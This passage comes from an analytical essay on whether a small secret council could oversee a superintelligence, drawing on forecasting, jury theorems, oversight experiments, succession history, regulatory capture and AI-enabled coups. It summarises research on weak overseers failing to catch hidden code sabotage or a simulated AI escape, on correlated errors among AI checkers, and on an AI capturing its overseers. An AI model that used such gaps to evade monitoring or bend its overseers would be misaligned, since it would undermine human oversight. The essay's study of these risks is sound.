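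People can identify good forecasters if somebody scores their forecasts properly. Tetlock thinks this requires independent judges who ask everyone the same questions over the same period, and forecasts in numbers, because a word like "possible" can mean almost anything. A secret council could easily insist on numbers and deadlines, but it would have more trouble finding independent judges or other forecasters to compare the system with.

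### From months to decades

Most of the questions in the IARPA tournament closed within a year. The decisions people might want a guardian superintelligence for could take decades to play out, and a good score over months is weak evidence of good judgment on those.

One reason is that a steward who serves for ten years will leave office before she can see the result of any thirty-year forecast she relied on. Skill at short-range forecasting may also not carry over to longer ranges. In Tetlock's first study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. A superintelligence might forecast accurately much further ahead, but the stewards couldn't confirm that by testing it on short-range questions such as next month's elections.

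A short record can also easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a hidden flaw causes the system to give disastrous advice on one in 100 major decisions. The chance that it gets through 30 decisions without a disaster is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, so the stewards would probably see a perfect record whether or not the system had the flaw. They would need about 300 major decisions without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 100. Even this assumes that the decisions are similar and that the stewards can recognise a disaster when it happens.

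Finally, choices between policies are harder to check than predictions. Tetlock could compare experts' predictions with what happened. If the stewards let the small bank fail and no crash follows, they can't tell whether they prevented a crash or ruined the bank's customers for nothing, because they only see the results of the policy they chose. Dahl saw a similar difficulty in nuclear strategy, where he thought even an expert's judgement depended less on superior knowledge than on impressions, intuitions and feelings.

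### Senator Rockefeller's letter

A few members of the US Congress were once in a position much like that of an informed council. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept certain international calls and emails inside the United States without a court order, if it believed that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The agency also collected records of phone calls and emails in bulk. Later that month, officials briefed the two senior members of each congressional intelligence committee, but not the other members.

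*Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) describes what followed, relying partly on the memories of Rockefeller and his staff. In October 2002 the agency's director, Michael Hayden, told a public hearing that he wanted a national dialogue, and asked the members to find out where Americans would draw the line between security and liberty. 31 of the 35 members of the two committees did not know that the programme existed.

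Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia, began receiving briefings in January 2003, when he became vice chairman of the Senate committee. After his second one, on 17 July, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney, who never replied. Rockefeller explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that the security rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

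The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said that the letter "puzzled" him, and The Washington Times (2005) reported that he scathingly disputed Rockefeller's claim to have had deep concerns at the time. Roberts may have been right about how worried his colleague seemed, but a calm senator would have been just as unable to assess the programme without a lawyer or an engineer.

The successful challenge came from inside the government. In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, began to re-examine the programme's legal basis and came to doubt that one part of it was legal. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme, and senior officials prepared to resign. Bush then withdrew permission for the bulk collection of internet records, which resumed later that year with a special court's approval.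 Unlike Rockefeller, the lawyers had the documents, the training to understand them, and leverage, because the White House wanted Comey's signature.

When the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, the administration cited its briefings as evidence that Congress had supported it. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported that some of the Democrats who had been briefed denied approving anything. Any council whose members receive information but can't investigate it runs the same risk. If the secret came out, the system's makers could say that nine respected people had known about it for years, and the public couldn't tell whether those people had understood what they heard.

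### Nine votes from one briefing

A defender might reply that nine stewards would be harder to mislead than one senator. Condorcet's theorem supports this only if the stewards judge independently. If nine stewards answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But if all nine simply accept one briefing that is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single steward who accepted the same briefing.

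Reading the briefing carefully doesn't help much. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, adding more competent jurors only makes a wrongful conviction more certain. Suppose each of the nine stewards interprets the briefing correctly 90 percent of the time. A majority of them then does so about 99.9 percent of the time, and their chance of reaching the right answer is:

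(0.70 × 0.999) + (0.30 × 0.001) ≈ 0.70

The second term covers the rare cases in which a majority misreads a misleading briefing and gets the right answer by accident.

Now suppose the briefing comes from the superintelligence and is right 99 percent of the time. Stewards who always defer to it will also be right 99 percent of the time, which is much better than the 90 percent they could manage on their own. But they provide no check on the system, because they repeat every mistake it makes.

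The stewards could instead judge each decision on separate evidence and object whenever they disagree with the system. Out of 1,000 decisions, the system would get ten wrong, and the stewards would catch about nine of these. They would also object to about 98 recommendations that were right. If they overruled the system every time they objected, they would lower its accuracy from 99 percent to 90. Their objections would be more useful as a reason to pause and review the decision, at least when a delay would do little harm and a mistake could be catastrophic.

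All of this requires evidence from sources other than the system. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The tension would be acute for stewards, because they would learn most of what they needed to know from the system. The better informed they became, the less independent they would be, even if the system never tried to persuade them.

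Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of loss in a panel of nine AI models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also judged. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives the number of effectively independent votes as:

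9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models matched the majority of human judges on 72 percent of the items, compared with about 94 percent expected from equally accurate models with independent errors. The best single model did almost as well as the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The human judges' errors overlapped less, which is some reason to prefer a varied group of people to a panel of models, though a weaker one if the people all read the same briefing.

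### Weaker judges and stronger models

Researchers have begun to measure how well a weaker judge can oversee a stronger AI model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games in which one model tried to get past another guarding against it. They rated the models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, allowing for a chain in which trusted models check somewhat stronger ones, which then check the next.

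| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a secret opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting sabotage hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. They come from simplified games, and the large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the results depend heavily on the task's design. Still, the gap between a steward and a superintelligence would presumably be far larger than 400 points.

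Debate also did best in an experiment with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. When two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

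The low starting point in the debate version is partly due to the design, since about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. But guessing between two options would be right half the time, so even 57.6 percent is a modest result. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, at 65.3 percent. An informed council that listens to one superintelligence is in the same position as the judges who had a single adviser and did not benefit from it.

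Debate helped weaker AI judges much less consistently. One model's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while another's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their answers. When the judges on a panel were all alike, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. On more varied panels, the reverse was true. If human groups behave similarly, a steward who correctly doubts the system may soon give in to eight like-minded colleagues.

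### Whether AI tools could do the checking

Stewards could use other AI systems to look for mistakes in the superintelligence's advice, as an auditor uses software to search accounts that nobody could read in full. This is probably the best reply to the problem that the superintelligence is more capable than the stewards, and there is some evidence for it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved difficult coding and logic problems, a critic commented on each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, reducing the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in those three. Further rounds of argument after the first written critique made no measurable difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the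 judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what it said, though this explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

For stewards, the second condition may be harder to meet. A judge can test a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input by running the program. Stewards have no comparable test for a claim that a treaty will make war more likely in 2070, so they can only decide which of two machines to believe.

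A more demanding approach is to test every answer before accepting it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 20 percent and the stewards run five independent checks, a false claim passes all of them at most about 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). A steward could rely on this without understanding how the system found its answer. But somebody has to devise the checks, know how often each one fails, and make sure they don't all fail on the same claims.

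That last requirement is hard to meet with AI checkers. If one checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, both will accept only 0.5 percent if their errors are independent, but 5 percent if the first makes every error the second makes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models and found that up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made almost no difference. In one comparison it reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and in another it raised the share slightly.

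Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and whether it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Stewards could use this method on questions they can't answer themselves, but it would miss cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

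Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, the models able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes it does.

A secret council would also have fewer tools. Critics built by rival companies, universities and other governments could check an openly governed system, and outside researchers could publish the cases in which those critics failed. The stewards would probably have to use tools from the company that built the system, or tools that the system had helped to build. A directing council could at least order the system to submit to these tools, while an informed council could run them only on what the system chose to show it.

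## Who comes after the first stewards

A council that outlasts one generation has to replace its stewards. Plato put great effort into selecting his guardians, yet he expected their successors to ruin the city.

### How Plato's city decays

In Book VIII of the *Republic*, Socrates admits that even the ideal city will not last. Its guardians are supposed to breed the best parents at the right times, but those times follow an obscure numerical law, and the guardians, wise as they are, eventually get them wrong. The resulting children are less able, and even the best of them, whom the guardians appoint as successors, are unworthy of their fathers' places. These new rulers neglect the arts and then physical training, so the next generation is less educated. In time the city's rulers can no longer tell who is gold, and fit to rule, from who is iron, and unfit people get into office. The rulers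 quarrel, divide up the land and houses, and enslave the people they used to protect.

Plato tells this story half in jest, but the decline it describes doesn't depend on the numerology. Guardians choose their own successors, so a mistake in one generation makes the next generation worse at choosing. A city with mediocre rulers could recover if other people were good at examining candidates, but in Plato's city the rulers do the examining. A stewardship council that fills its own seats has the same problem, and if it is secret, no outsider can point out that its standards are slipping.

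### The Nocturnal Council

Plato designed a more careful arrangement in the *Laws*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among his last dialogues. The Nocturnal Council meets daily between dawn and sunrise to discuss the city's laws. It includes the ten oldest guardians of the law, people who have won honours for virtue, and the present and former heads of education. Each member brings a younger man, aged thirty to forty.

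In Plato's *Laws*, the council's other members have to approve each young recruit. If they reject him, they keep the proposal secret, especially from the man himself. Plato compares the city to a head in which the young members are the eyes, quick to notice what is going on, and the old members are the reason. Successors therefore spend years on the council before they take over, so a death doesn't force a hurried choice.

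Plato adds some protection against bad recruits. If a recruit proves unworthy, the whole council blames the member who invited him. The rest of the city watches the young members and honours or disgraces them according to how they do. Travellers over fifty also visit other cities and report what they learned, so the council hears ideas its own members would not have had.

A secret council could copy the pairing of old and young, and it could easily hide its rejections, since it can study a candidate for years without telling her. But the public couldn't watch its recruits and foreign experts couldn't advise it, because neither group would know the council existed.

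Plato's council is fairly closed as well. Nobody may join without working through the proofs that the gods exist, so every new member shares the founders' theology. A traveller who comes home with corrupt ideas must keep away from everyone, and may face execution if he meddles with education or the laws. Once the council exists, its members decide how much authority they should have. Plato seems to have known this was risky, since he compares it to staking the whole state on a throw of the dice.

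### Whether to name an heir

Suppose a council has a chair whose opinion usually decides things. If she names a successor, he gains from her death or disgrace, and people who want favours later will start to gather around him. If she names nobody, her colleagues have to prepare for a struggle over who succeeds her when she dies, and whoever moves first has an advantage.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) call these the crown-prince problem and the coordination problem in *Delivering Stability*. They tested the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that primogeniture, or inheritance by the oldest son, eases both, because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait.

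Their data covered 961 monarchs in 42 European states from 1000 to 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, in which an elite usually chose among members of a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne went to the ruler's next oldest brother. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic enemies murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
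|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Europe changed in many other ways as primogeniture spread, so these differences could have other causes. Kokkonen and Sundell adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats, the age of the state and the general trend over time, and the risk of deposition was still 63 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. It was also about two thirds lower when they compared each state only with itself under different rules, although just 12 states changed their rule. In that comparison, deposition was about two and a half times as likely under seniority as under election. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with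 one of similar age.

The main doubt is about cause and effect, since kings who were already secure may have found it easier to leave the throne to their sons. Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs succeeded by their brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by their sons. This result is weaker because someone who overthrows a king seldom gives the crown to the king's son, so the deposition may explain the successor rather than the reverse. They acknowledge this problem.

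Primogeniture brought stability by giving up on finding the best person. Kokkonen and Sundell quote Rousseau, who wrote that people had preferred to risk having children or imbeciles as rulers rather than argue over the choice of good kings. But foreign enemies were at first more likely to depose kings under primogeniture, and this took two or three centuries to reverse. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a later book on 27 monarchies, also notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult rulers who were readier for battle.

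Primogeniture avoided succession struggles by choosing the heir automatically, whether or not he was fit to rule. A stewardship council can't easily do the same, because it justifies its power by claiming that its members are exceptionally fit. Filling seats automatically would mean giving up that claim, while debating who is fittest would bring back the struggles over succession.

A council of nine has an advantage over a king, since its members seldom die all at once and the survivors can fill one seat at a time. Secrecy makes this advantage less reliable. Every heir the stewards name is one more person who knows, but if they name none, a single plane crash could kill everyone who knew the council existed. If a directing council died out, the system would keep following the council's last orders or obey whoever found the access codes. If an informed council died out, the system would decide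 whom to tell next.

### How co-optation narrows a council

Filling one seat at a time can eliminate a minority view if the remaining members choose each replacement. Suppose nine stewards divide six to three on how much the system should interfere in people's lives. If the six always choose somebody who agrees with them, the minority will be gone once its three members have left.

Fairer choices would only slow this down. Suppose members leave in random order, and each newcomer shares the view of one of the eight remaining stewards, picked at random. Neither side then has an advantage. At the start, half of all possible pairs of stewards disagree. On average, each replacement reduces that share by one thirty-sixth, so after 45 replacements, or five times the size of the council, it is:

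0.5 × (35/36)⁴⁵ ≈ 14 percent

After 90 replacements it is about 4 percent. Once everyone agrees, the other view can't return, because no member holds it. In a third of cases, the whole council ends up holding what was the minority view.

A secret council can recruit only people whom the stewards already know or have quietly investigated, and each newcomer learns the job from the same colleagues and the same system. Newcomers would still have ideas of their own, so the council wouldn't become uniform automatically. But the more alike the stewards become, the more likely they are to miss the same mistakes.

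### A founding aim after ten turnovers

A council that has become uniform may have united around something its founders never wanted. Suppose that each full turnover of the membership keeps the founding aim with probability 0.95, independently of the other turnovers. The chance that the aim survives is then:

- After ten turnovers: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent.
- After twenty turnovers: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

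If the council turns over every twenty years, ten turnovers take two centuries and twenty take four. A council that kept its aim with probability 0.99 at each turnover would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping it through ten.

Plato's story suggests that the turnovers would not be independent, because people who have partly lost sight of the aim are worse at choosing others who share it. If the probability that the aim survives a turnover falls by one percentage point each time, from 0.95 to 0.86, the chance that it survives all ten is only about 37 percent. But the calculation assumes that a lost aim is never recovered, and later stewards might read the founders' papers and return to it.

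Losing the aim is bad only if the founders were right. In 1700, most of Europe's most respected statesmen probably accepted slavery and thought that women had no place in government. If they had founded a council, successors who followed them perfectly would still be governing by those views today, and most people now alive should be glad that this didn't happen.

Drift from the founders' aim is not a good way to correct it. Stewards may change their aim because they have learned something, but also because they misunderstood the original aim, stopped caring about it or came to enjoy their power. The British campaign against the slave trade changed opinions partly because formerly enslaved people could publish accounts of what had happened to them. People harmed by a hidden council's aim can't send it evidence or petitions, so when its aim changed, the change would less often be for good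 reasons.

### Tegmark's four trade-offs

Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, includes this problem among four trade-offs that people in control of a superintelligence would face.

| Trade-off | One danger | The opposite danger |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | A single leader can be efficient, but power corrupts and succession is risky | Shared leadership may be more stable but less efficient |
| Inner threats | Members collude, or one of them takes over | Power breaks up into factions and bureaucracy |
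| Outer threats | An open leadership lets outsiders, including the AI, change its values | A closed leadership doesn't learn or adapt |
| Goal stability | Too much change can turn a utopia into a dystopia | Too little change leaves the goals unsuited to new technology |

Tegmark warns that noble goals could turn into horrible ones within a few generations. He observes that most organisations fall apart after years or decades, and considers the Catholic Church, which has lasted two thousand years, the most successful exception. Yet some critics say it has changed too little, for example on contraception, while conservative cardinals think it has lost its way.

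Threats from outside are especially hard for a secret council to handle. It shuts out nearly all of humanity, so it learns little from the people it affects, while the AI can talk to the stewards every day. The council could easily fail to adapt to what people want and also let the AI change its values.

### Iran's guardianship of the jurist

Popes appoint the cardinals who elect the next pope. Iran's system is similarly circular, but it includes a public election. Its official doctrine, the guardianship of the jurist, gives final authority over the state to an expert in Islamic law, the supreme leader. Voters elect the 88 clerics of the Assembly of Experts, who choose the leader and can legally dismiss him, though they have never done so. But the Guardian Council decides who may stand for the Assembly. The leader appoints six of the Council's twelve members, and parliament elects the other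 six from names put forward by the head of the judiciary, whom the leader also appoints. The leader therefore influences who sits in the Assembly that can dismiss him and will choose his successor.

Naming an heir in advance didn't work well in Iran. In 1985 the Assembly named Hussein-Ali Montazeri to succeed Ruhollah Khomeini, the first supreme leader. Montazeri later protested against mass executions of prisoners, and Khomeini forced him out in March 1989. Khomeini died that June. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the politician Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani told the Assembly that Khomeini, on his deathbed, had whispered Ali Khamenei's name to him. The Assembly chose Khamenei, who ruled for almost 37 years.

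On 28 February 2026, a US-Israeli strike killed Khamenei. According to NDTV, the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric took over his duties until the Assembly could choose a successor. Institut kurde's *Intrigue, Power Plays and Rivalries*, which draws on interviews with Iranian officials, clerics and members of the Revolutionary Guards, reports that Khamenei had named three possible successors to close advisers. His son Mojtaba wasn't among them, and probably would not have become leader if his father had died a natural death.

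The Assembly chose Mojtaba Khamenei on 8 March. Al-Monitor's sources described the Guards, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces, as the kingmakers. The Guards argued that the war required a quick decision and a leader who defied the United States. Bombs had hit the Assembly's hall, so it met at an undisclosed location. One of its members, Mohsen Heydari, said on state television that some of his colleagues could not attend or did not hear about the vote. He said the meeting reached its two-thirds quorum and 85 to 90 percent of those present supported Mojtaba Khamenei. If only the minimum of 59 members attended, as few as about 50 of the 88 members may have supported him. The number may be higher, since NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group, reports Heydari as saying a large majority took part.

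The New Arab's *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?* (2026) notes that this was the first time the office had passed from father to son since the 1979 revolution, which overthrew a hereditary monarchy. The analyst Ali Alfoneh, quoted in RFE/RL's *Iran Sends Message Of 'Defiance' By Picking Mojtaba Khamenei*, summed up the message as "You kill one Khamenei, we give you another". Defiance has little to do with who is the best jurist, though it may be a good reason to choose a leader in wartime.

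The strike injured the new leader, who has not appeared in public since. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he missed his father's main funeral ceremonies and sent no written message. In July, *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) said that a group of military, religious and civilian figures was making the decisions and that it was unclear how much power he had. He now seems to have more. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 5 December 2026) describes him as consolidating power through written messages and chosen deputies. In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, in charge of the body responsible for national security policy.

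The war makes Iran an unusual test, since few procedures would work smoothly under bombing. But a stewardship council might also have to replace members during an emergency, and Iran shows how much influence armed insiders can then have over the people with the formal right to choose. Iranians at least know the office exists and can ask whether the man who holds it is really in charge. If a secret steward died, her colleagues or the system could keep making decisions in her name, and nobody outside would notice.

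### Whether AI ends the succession problem

A defender of the council could reply that these problems arise because rulers die and later generations misunderstand their instructions, and that advanced AI could prevent both. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how this could work. Computers can store many copies of a detailed description of someone's values and use the copies to repair errors. AI systems that share those values could then run institutions that pursue them, without ageing or dying as human officials do. If computers become able to emulate human brains, the rulers themselves could last too. The paper concludes that such institutions could pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but it does not argue that this would be good.

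The institution is feasible only if somebody first gives the AI the intended values and the institution is strong enough to resist any rival. If the AI has the wrong values, the institution will preserve a mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution. A secret council couldn't ask for that agreement, so it would have to gain the same strength without anyone noticing.

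Stored instructions also need interpretation. Stewards who tell the system to protect everyone equally may never have considered whether "everyone" includes digital minds. An emulated founder could answer the question, but she might change her mind over the centuries. The system could reset her to her original state before each question, which would stop the drift but also stop her from learning anything. The council's goals would then be as stable as possible, but it would face the danger Tegmark describes of never adapting.

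If lock-in worked, nearly everything would depend on the first selection. Suppose that, without it, each full turnover turns a good council bad with probability 0.05 and a bad council good with probability 0.20. In the long run, the council is bad for this share of the time:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20 percent

Locking in the founders' rule looks better on average than leaving it to their successors if the founders have a 10 percent chance of being bad, but worse if the chance is 30 percent. These numbers are invented, and the average also doesn't show how long bad rule could last. Without lock-in, a bad council lasts for five turnovers on average (1/0.20) before things improve for a while, whereas a locked-in bad council would last as long as the institution survived.

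Death has often been the only way to get rid of a bad autocrat, and Mao Zedong could have maintained his policies if he had been kept alive. Members of a directing council could order the system to keep them alive. An informed council couldn't give that order, but the system that holds the power doesn't age, so its makers' first choice of values could become permanent anyway. In both cases, the founders would have to judge their own fitness, and those with bad values may be as confident as those with good ones.

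## How a council could be captured

A council is captured when it comes to serve someone other than the public, which can happen even if it replaces its stewards smoothly for generations. Outsiders could gain leverage over the stewards, the stewards could use the system for their own ends, or the system could bring the stewards under its influence. The amount of harm depends on whether the stewards command the system.

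| Direction of capture | Directing council | Informed council |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders capture the stewards | The outsiders can command the system | The outsiders learn secrets and can lobby the system, but cannot command it |
| Stewards turn the system to their own ends | A majority can simply give the order | They would have to talk the system into it |
| The system captures the stewards | The system in effect writes its own orders | The system keeps the power it already had and loses its only human critics |

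### How industries capture their regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulators often end up serving the industries they oversee. This can happen without bribery, because each firm has far more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers £2 a year and brings ten firms £2 million each. Every firm will pay lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule, but hardly any customer will spend a day fighting it to save £2. The regulators also get most of their information from the firms, and may hope to work for them later. After years of meetings, they may honestly come to see the industry's problems as the firms do.

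A standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 until the late 1970s controlled which airlines could fly between American states and what they charged. It let in no new major airlines during that time. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control, and they charged about half as much over similar distances. Economists publicised the comparison, a Senate subcommittee held hearings in 1975, and Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

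A hidden council would have no unregulated rival whose results people could compare with its own. No reporters would cover it, and no legislature or court could question its members.

Secrecy is the council's best defence against capture, because most of the people who lobby an ordinary regulator wouldn't know that the nine stewards existed. But some outsiders would know: the company that built the system, perhaps a few of its investors and some security officials, and any foreign spy service that had found out. Rival lobbies partly offset each other's influence on a public agency, whereas these few would have no other lobbies to compete with. Anyone who discovered the council could also blackmail the stewards by threatening to reveal it.

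### Five days at OpenAI

Even stewards who haven't been bribed or blackmailed may be unable to act against the people they depend on. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, whatever investors thought. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified in 2026 that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she added that this structure required the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling them.

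On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later cited a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman testified that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Newsday, 2026). Both testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, brought against OpenAI and lost.

The dismissal lasted less than a week. By Monday morning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that it was hiring Altman, and by later that day an estimated 97 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter against the board, according to Michigan Public (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that they threatened to move to Microsoft if the board did not resign. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors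 who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its broad discretion, but gave important stakeholders no notice and did not expect to destabilise the company. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the board did not remove him over concerns about product safety.

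Investors and staff may have defeated the one body that was supposed to put the mission first, or nearly everyone who knew the company may have stopped a hasty decision by a handful of directors. Either way, the board's legal power had little effect once the people who did the work and supplied the computers refused to accept its decision.

A secret directing council would be weaker still in such a dispute. If it voted to restrict the system and the company that runs the data centres ignored the vote, the stewards couldn't appeal to the public or to a judge without revealing what they were. OpenAI's directors could have explained themselves to the public, though they said very little.

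Lawfare concluded that companies should do more to insulate such overseers from the profit motive and the company hierarchy. That would ease pressure over salaries and careers, though it wouldn't have kept OpenAI's staff from leaving. But overseers who are harder to pressure are also harder to stop if somebody captures them anyway. *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk* compares the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic with those at Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors chose their own successors to protect a social mission after Unilever bought the company. It advises regulators not to count on most firms to install such guardians voluntarily, at least without a kill switch.

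OpenAI's board was defeated because it needed the company's 770 employees to keep working. A council with a superintelligence that obeys it directly could avoid that problem, but employees would then be unable to stop the council by threatening to quit.

### Why a small council favours its own members

Selectorate theory explains why rulers who depend on few people tend to serve few people. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as safety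 and the rule of law.

In their example, a leader has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, so they will prefer the public good. Their preference changes at 50 supporters, where each one's share of the money is also $20.

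The same arithmetic applies to a council of nine whose chair needs five votes to stay in charge. Suppose the chair has 100 units of benefits to hand out:

- Shared among five stewards: 100 / 5 = 20 units each.
- Shared among five million supporters: 100 / 5,000,000 = 0.00002 units each.

Now suppose the chair could instead spend the 100 units on a vaccine worth 0.01 units to every person. If the chair needed five million supporters, they would prefer the vaccine, which is worth 500 times as much to each of them as an equal share of the 100 units. The chair could therefore win their support with fewer units by providing public goods. Five stewards would each prefer their 20 units.

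The size of the selectorate matters too. In the model, a supporter who helps a challenger to power has a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new coalition. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters out of a million can keep them with small rewards, because each would have only a 0.1 percent chance of a place under a new leader. A steward's chance would be 5/9, or about 56 percent, so the chair would have to be generous to the other stewards, but not to anyone else.

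The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. A 2003 book by the same researchers reported that larger coalitions were associated with better government in many countries, even after allowing for how democratic each country was. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a flaw in the book's method, which counted any effect shared by coalition size and democracy as an effect of coalition size alone. When they controlled for democracy directly, most of the important findings disappeared, and one reversed, with larger coalitions associated with lower government spending.

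This criticism doesn't help the case for the council much. The council has a tiny coalition and isn't democratic, so it would probably serve the public badly whether coalition size or democracy matters more. But if the benefits of democracy come mainly from things like a free press and open opposition, enlarging a secret council from nine members to ninety would achieve little.

Defenders have a better reply when it comes to medicine and money, because a superintelligence could produce so much of both that the stewards might not have to choose between themselves and everyone else. Luxuries for five people would take up almost none of its output, and even selfish stewards might happily cure everyone's diseases as well. But the stewards can have rank, protection from investigation or the final say over what happens only if others do not, so they might make people rich and still never consider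 giving them a vote.

### Rulers who need nobody's help

Selectorate theory assumes that every ruler depends on the support of other people. Even a tyrant needs soldiers to shoot and clerks to collect taxes, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament.

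In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and researchers. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. And a few people could gain the kind of exclusive access that a directing council has by design, to abilities such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

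*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, examines how leaders respond to a threat of revolution. They can buy off the public with more public goods, or make revolt harder by restricting freedoms such as assembly and information. Their choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. Governments with income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to become more repressive, while those that relied on citizens' work were more likely to make concessions. The output of factories and farms run by a superintelligence would be an extreme case of income that needs little work from citizens.

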